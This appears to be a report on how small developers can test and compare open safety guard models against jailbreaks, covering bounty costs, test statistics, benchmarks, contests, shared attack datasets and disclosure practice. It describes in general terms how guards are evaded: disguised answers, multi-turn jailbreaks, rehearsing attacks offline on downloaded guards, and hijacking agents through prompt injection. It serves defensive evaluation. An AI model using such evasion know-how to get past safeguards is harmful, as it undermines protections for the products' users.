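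None of these researchers measured how long a determined person would need to get past the guards, so the developer can't learn that from their tests. Young doesn't report how long the 145 new prompts took to write. Qi and colleagues' software needed fewer than three tries to get past Qwen3Guard, but only after it had collected 200 attack strategies, so the number of tries is a poor measure of the total effort. A novice who wanted usable instructions from a product behind one of these guards might need ten minutes or several weeks.

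## What the testing costs and what a small developer can use instead

Prize money is the visible part of what a large developer spends on human attackers, and it is surprisingly small. In its first bounty, Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. The rate ranges from $13 to $29 across the confidence interval for the hours.

The bounty was cheap because it paid only for success. Anthropic received 113 reports, so at least 70 of the 183 active participants probably earned nothing. If a firm of professional testers had done the same work at, say, $150 an hour, it would have cost about $708,000.

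A small developer can't count on attracting outside attackers on the same terms. About 800 people applied to attack Claude, and far fewer would want to attack a homework app's filter. Skilled attackers may also be getting scarcer. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks fewer people are now able and willing to attack the newest systems. Many of these systems are agents, which browse the web and act for the user, and attacking them takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

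### Costs beyond the prize money

Staff time probably costs far more than the prizes. The study of Anthropic's four later systems has 29 authors, all Anthropic employees. Cunningham and colleagues credit two of them with attacking the classifiers, one with supporting the red-teaming programme and fifteen with infrastructure and monitoring. Even one month's work from each of the 29 would total more than two years. HackerOne's staff also helped run the bounty.

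Grading needs reference answers, rubrics and people to check the results. FAR.AI needed outside specialists and five of its own red-teamers to do this work for its leaderboard. A large developer can get reference answers from a helpful-only version of its own model. FAR.AI had no such model, so Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly released model, to write both the requests and the reference answers. A small developer could do the same, but would then have to keep the answers about weapons secure.

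Testing also has legal costs. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at the data company Scale AI removed sensitive material from a set of human-written jailbreaks and had lawyers help them check the rest against US export controls before the company released it. An organiser who lets outsiders attack a system also has to vet them, give them secure access and pay for their computing. Computing alone can cost more than the prizes. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, the 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of OpenAI's automated testing would cost $200,000.

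The organiser then has to fix what the attackers find. Each fix requires new training data, retraining, another check for false alarms and another round of attacks. Anthropic went through four designs this way, and there is no published figure for the total cost.

### What a small test can detect

Participants in Anthropic's bounty found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the production system. Suppose a small developer had an equally strong system and equally skilled testers. A test of 5,000 queries would then find, on average,

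5,000 / 198,000 ≈ 0.025

vulnerabilities, and about 97.5% of such tests would find none. The table gives the same calculation for weaker systems, on the simplifying assumption that each query has the same independent chance of success.

| Queries per high-risk vulnerability | Average number found in 5,000 queries | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 198,000 (Anthropic's production system) | 0.025 | 97.5% |
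| 53,500 (Anthropic's old design) | 0.09 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

A developer who finds nothing in 5,000 queries can be 95% confident only that the system's rate is below about three vulnerabilities per 5,000 queries. That limit is nearly 120 times the rate for Anthropic's production system, so the result gives almost no evidence about whether the two are comparable. If vulnerabilities were as rare as in Anthropic's system, the developer would need about 593,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take some 5,200 hours at the pace of Anthropic's participants.

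But the last row of the table shows that a small test will almost certainly expose a system with one such vulnerability per thousand queries. An even smaller test is enough to check whether single harmful messages get past the guard. If a guard misses a fifth of misspelled harmful requests, testing it on thirty such requests will reveal at least one miss 99.9% of the time. A small developer can therefore often find a guard's weaknesses at little cost, even though it can't show that the guard is strong.

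### Whether a small developer can afford to test

Almost any company can afford to run known attacks. FAR.AI's random search cost a total of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, calculated by multiplying the average cost per jailbreak by the number found. Both searches began with 1,000 attacks on each of 40 requests, so an attempt cost at most about 9 cents on Grok 4.5 and 13 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, 5,000 attempts would cost no more than about $460 to $630. Testing a guard by itself should cost less, because most guards return a short label instead of a long answer.

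Those figures exclude the software and the people who built it. The results from a given budget also depend on the tester's expertise. On Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's red-teamer succeeded about twelve times as often as the random search, just by knowing which techniques to combine. Someone who could invent new techniques would be even more valuable and harder to hire.

Repairing a guard is a larger obstacle than testing it. A small developer who finds a weakness in a downloaded guard usually can't retrain it, and fine-tuning it may make it start blocking harmless messages. The developer can still change the threshold, add a second guard, switch to another one or remove the feature that attackers exploit. These remedies are crude, but they make even a test costing a few hundred dollars worthwhile, because the developer can run it before choosing a guard.

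Most small developers can afford to run a few thousand known attacks, but few could pay for a continuing programme of new attacks and repairs. It would also be wasteful for each of them to try, since thousands of companies may use the same guard model. If 500 of those companies contributed $190 each, they could match the prize money in Anthropic's first bounty.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Version 1.0 requires a model's safeguards to stop known or easily discovered jailbreaks of the listed kinds from reliably getting usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. It covers the leaderboard's 67 techniques and leaves adaptive attacks to a later version. Timm and colleagues say a company can meet the standard with defences that others have already published and used in products.

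FAR.AI couldn't apply this standard to an open guard alone, because a guard doesn't answer requests. It could test an open model running behind an open guard, since the test needs only an ordinary chat interface. So far, FAR.AI has reported results for seven models, all closed. A small developer would have trouble getting the details needed to run the test, because FAR.AI offers the unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers, and most small companies are none of these.

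The recommended defences would also be hard for some small developers to copy. Timm and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals as well as filtering its inputs and outputs. A developer who runs an open model can do all of this in principle, though training a monitor on internal signals takes skill and data. A developer who rents a model can usually filter only the text. Many small developers have only a text filter, and Timm and colleagues warn against relying on text filters alone because attackers can disguise what they write.

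The standard's focus on weapons and cyberattacks doesn't suit most small products. If the product uses an open model, someone who wants help with a weapon can download that model and run it without the product's guard. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test in which "abliterated" open models, which people have altered to remove their refusals, had almost no safeguards left.

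### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, covers a wider range of harms. Its jailbreak benchmark measures how often a system gives unsafe answers to harmful prompts, first without jailbreaks and then with them. The difference is called the "Resilience Gap". *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that in the draft version, 35 of 39 text models got lower grades under attack, and their average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points. In February, MLCommons (2026) introduced a new method that starts from a classification of attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that in the first full version, from October, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 points.

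The smaller gap doesn't show that models became safer between the two versions, because MLCommons also revised its method. The gap can mislead even within one version. A system whose unsafe answers rise from 2% to 12% under attack has a gap of ten points. A system that goes from 40% to 45% has a gap of only five but is much more dangerous, so a buyer should also look at the rate under attack.

Grading errors are another problem. MLCommons gives the draft's automatic grader a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7% and a "false safe" rate of 17.1%. If the first figure is the share of safe answers that the grader marked unsafe, a system that gave only safe answers would appear to give unsafe ones about 30% of the time. MLCommons warned against using the draft for high-stakes decisions. In the first full version, jailbreaks made little difference to some systems and seemed to make others safer. MLCommons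 plans to investigate these results with a better grader and more human labels.

A small developer can use only part of this today. MLCommons keeps the attacks private so that nobody can misuse them or train a model to pass. It does publish 12,000 practice prompts from its ordinary safety benchmark, and it has a form for developers to ask about testing their own systems. The prompts help check a guard's everyday performance, but they are not jailbreaks. The draft jailbreak results covered open models without naming them, so a developer couldn't look up a particular model. MLCommons plans to offer the benchmark as a service, which would help small companies most if the price were low.

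Testing a complete product through such a service twice, once with its guard on and once with it off, would show how much the guard contributed. However, the results might be biased towards some guards. MLCommons built the grader for its safety benchmark by combining and fine-tuning open safety models. If a product's guard came from the same family as one of those models, the grader might miss the same harmful answers as the guard and count them as safe.

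### Contests and shared attack data

Gray Swan's Arena is a public platform where people compete for prizes by attacking AI systems. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, on prompt injection against agents, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reports that new scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November.

The sponsors are paying for attacks on agents, so the contest will probably reveal little about open guards. Gray Swan also runs private contests for large developers, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. A guard's maker, or a group of companies that use the guard, could in principle sponsor a similar contest. Meta, which makes Llama Guard, already pays for part of the current one.

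For now, the Arena may be more useful to a small developer as a place to learn. It has challenges for beginners even between large contests. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson has an interest in attracting participants, but his estimate is plausible for the simpler attacks that a small test would use.

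Contests can also produce data that everyone can use. In March 2026, the mobile industry association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi invited people to attack language models in African languages. The 320 participants made more than 42,000 attempts, which the organisers reduced to 4,216 validated tests in eight languages, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. A third of the tests are in Swahili. Only about 135 are in Akan, enough to reveal a very weak guard but not to distinguish between two similar ones. The organisers haven't published results for any model, so developers have to run the tests themselves.

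Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,010 expert-written prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, 500 of them public. Each has a harmless counterpart, so a developer can check whether a guard distinguishes the two or just reacts to alarming subjects. But the harmless prompts can't show how many ordinary customers the guard would block. A guard that allowed all 500 could still wrongly block up to about 0.6% of such prompts, twelve times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system. The developer can measure how often the guard blocks ordinary customers better and more cheaply on its own traffic.

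Scale AI's older collection contains 537 jailbreaks that people carried out over several messages. These got past the defences more than 70% of the time, although the reported success rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences were in single digits. A company may not be allowed to use the collection, because Li and colleagues released it for research under a non-commercial licence and require an application.

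A short program can send prompts like these to a guard and count the misses. The results will make any guard trained on the same prompts look better than it is. A developer can reduce this problem by rewording the public prompts, which revealed inflated results for some of the Granite Guardian models in Bassani and Sanchez's test. The rewording takes an afternoon and no special equipment.

### Renting a model that its developer has tested

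A small developer can also build on a hosted model from a company that tests its own safeguards by attacking them. Anyone who can open an account and accept the terms can do this, and it is probably the best of these substitutes for protection against weapons misuse. The company pays for the testing and can fix a weakness for every customer at once.

The advantage depends on which company the developer chooses, as FAR.AI's results for Google and SpaceXAI showed, and it also varies within a company. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that the same model may have different safeguards depending on the platform and the kind of customer, and recommends that companies report on each major version of the service separately. Without such reports, a small developer can't be sure that a published result applies to the service it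 rents.

Open models used as agents can be much easier to hijack than closed ones. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's comparison, attackers took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and of NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The comparison covers only one open model and one kind of attack, but it matters to a developer planning to let an open model browse the web. Gray Swan is releasing twelve safety benchmarks developed with NVIDIA, which may give users of open models more evidence about how safe those models are.

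Renting also has disadvantages unrelated to attacks. The developer must send users' messages to another company, which may be unacceptable for a clinic or a law firm. The provider can make its filters stricter without asking, or lose the right to offer the model, as Anthropic did for 18 days with Claude Fable 5. And a provider's weapons filters won't enforce the rules of a children's forum, so many small developers will need their own guard anyway.

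### Why results do not carry over

A company that uses an open guard can't assume that Anthropic's results apply to its own system. Each result applies to one version of a classifier, with a particular threshold and policy, protecting a particular model. Changing any of these can change the outcome. In one comparison, Qwen3Guard's detection rate nearly halved when "controversial" texts no longer counted as unsafe. A guard that works well with one chat model may also do worse with a more capable one that can decode disguised requests that the guard can't.

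A small developer can learn more from the kinds of attack that large laboratories report than from the attacks' success rates. For example, disguised answers got past Anthropic's old design, and a developer can respond by having its guard check the request and the answer together, if the guard accepts both. Anthropic's software also let text through after the classifier had flagged it, a fault that any developer can check for in an hour or two.

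Much of this knowledge stays private, however. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid participants to disclose vulnerabilities without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's nondisclosure terms cover all findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these terms leave it unclear whether a participant may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its models. The same uncertainty presumably applies if a participant finds that the jailbreak also defeats Llama Guard.

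Some secrecy is justified, especially for open guards. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can change its own classifiers and then let the finder describe the attack with little danger. Meta can release a better Llama Guard, but it can't replace the copies that companies have already installed, and some of those will stay in use for years. Publishing a working attack after the fix would still endanger everyone who hadn't updated.

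Attackers can also practise in private on a downloaded guard model. Once they find a wording that reliably gets past it, they need to send only a few messages to the real product, too few for its owner to notice a pattern.

Defenders of open guards reply that openness also helps the people trying to protect systems, and the record supports them. Outside researchers found the weaknesses in Granite Guardian and Llama Guard because they could download them. DARWIN-Guard could strengthen Qwen3Guard because Qwen3Guard's weights were public, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can repair Anthropic's classifiers.

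An attacker benefits from an openly released guard as soon as one wording gets past it, while a small developer benefits only after somebody has found the weakness, trained a better guard and published it, and the developer has heard about it and installed it. Openness probably helps defenders more than attackers when a company has its own researchers, but it probably helps attackers more when a company installs a guard and never updates it. Such a company can make it less useful for attackers to practise on their own copy of the guard by keeping its threshold secret or adding a second guard that it doesn't name, but an attacker may still find wordings that get past most combinations.

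### Proposals for better disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want frontier developers to make four changes now. Non-disclosure agreements should cover the full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the vulnerability is fixed or a set period has passed. The agreements should also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish their standard for judging a jailbreak's severity, accept reports all year and regularly share attack data with one another.

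Jailbreaks can be hard to report today. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a more open arrangement, at least for cybersecurity. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding at a time coordinated with Anthropic, though Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

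Barton-Cooper and Gleave's longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish statistics on how long fixes took. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre. The tool is at an early stage and works only if companies choose to respond.

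These proposals don't mention the makers or users of open guards. Meta, Google and OpenAI make both open guards and frontier models, so they could include their guards in any new reporting programme without much trouble. Extending the sharing of attack data to other guard makers would be harder, because the existing agreement covers only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A small company or academic team that trains guards would have no access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could securely host shared data for training classifiers, which could help open guards a great deal if their makers were allowed to use it.

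The Forum's proposal for grading jailbreaks suits open guards less well. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from November 2026 that scores a cybersecurity jailbreak from zero to three on four points: how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The gain counts most, and the Forum measures it against what attackers can already get elsewhere. A jailbreak that defeats an open guard in front of an ordinary open model would therefore usually score close to zero, since the attacker could run the model without the guard. That is reasonable for a scale meant for serious cyberattacks, but a company whose users are children would need a different one, because the same jailbreak could matter a great deal to it.

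GovAI's recommendations would be easier to adapt, although they were written for frontier developers and biological misuse. GovAI wants companies to report results on shared benchmarks for each kind of biological risk, false-positive rates on harmless prompts, and how easily attackers can get past the safeguards. The maker of a guard model could publish all of this without revealing any attacks. Meta gives only an average over 13 categories for Llama Guard 4, so even a breakdown by category would be a large improvement.

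A clearinghouse for open guards would also have to reach their users, and nobody has a list of those users. CERT handles the same problem in software security by publishing an advisory once a fix exists, so that anyone who uses the software can learn which versions are unsafe. An advisory about a guard would name the affected versions and describe the weakness in general terms. Attackers would also learn from it which old copies to look for, but a small developer who never hears about a weakness has no reason to update.
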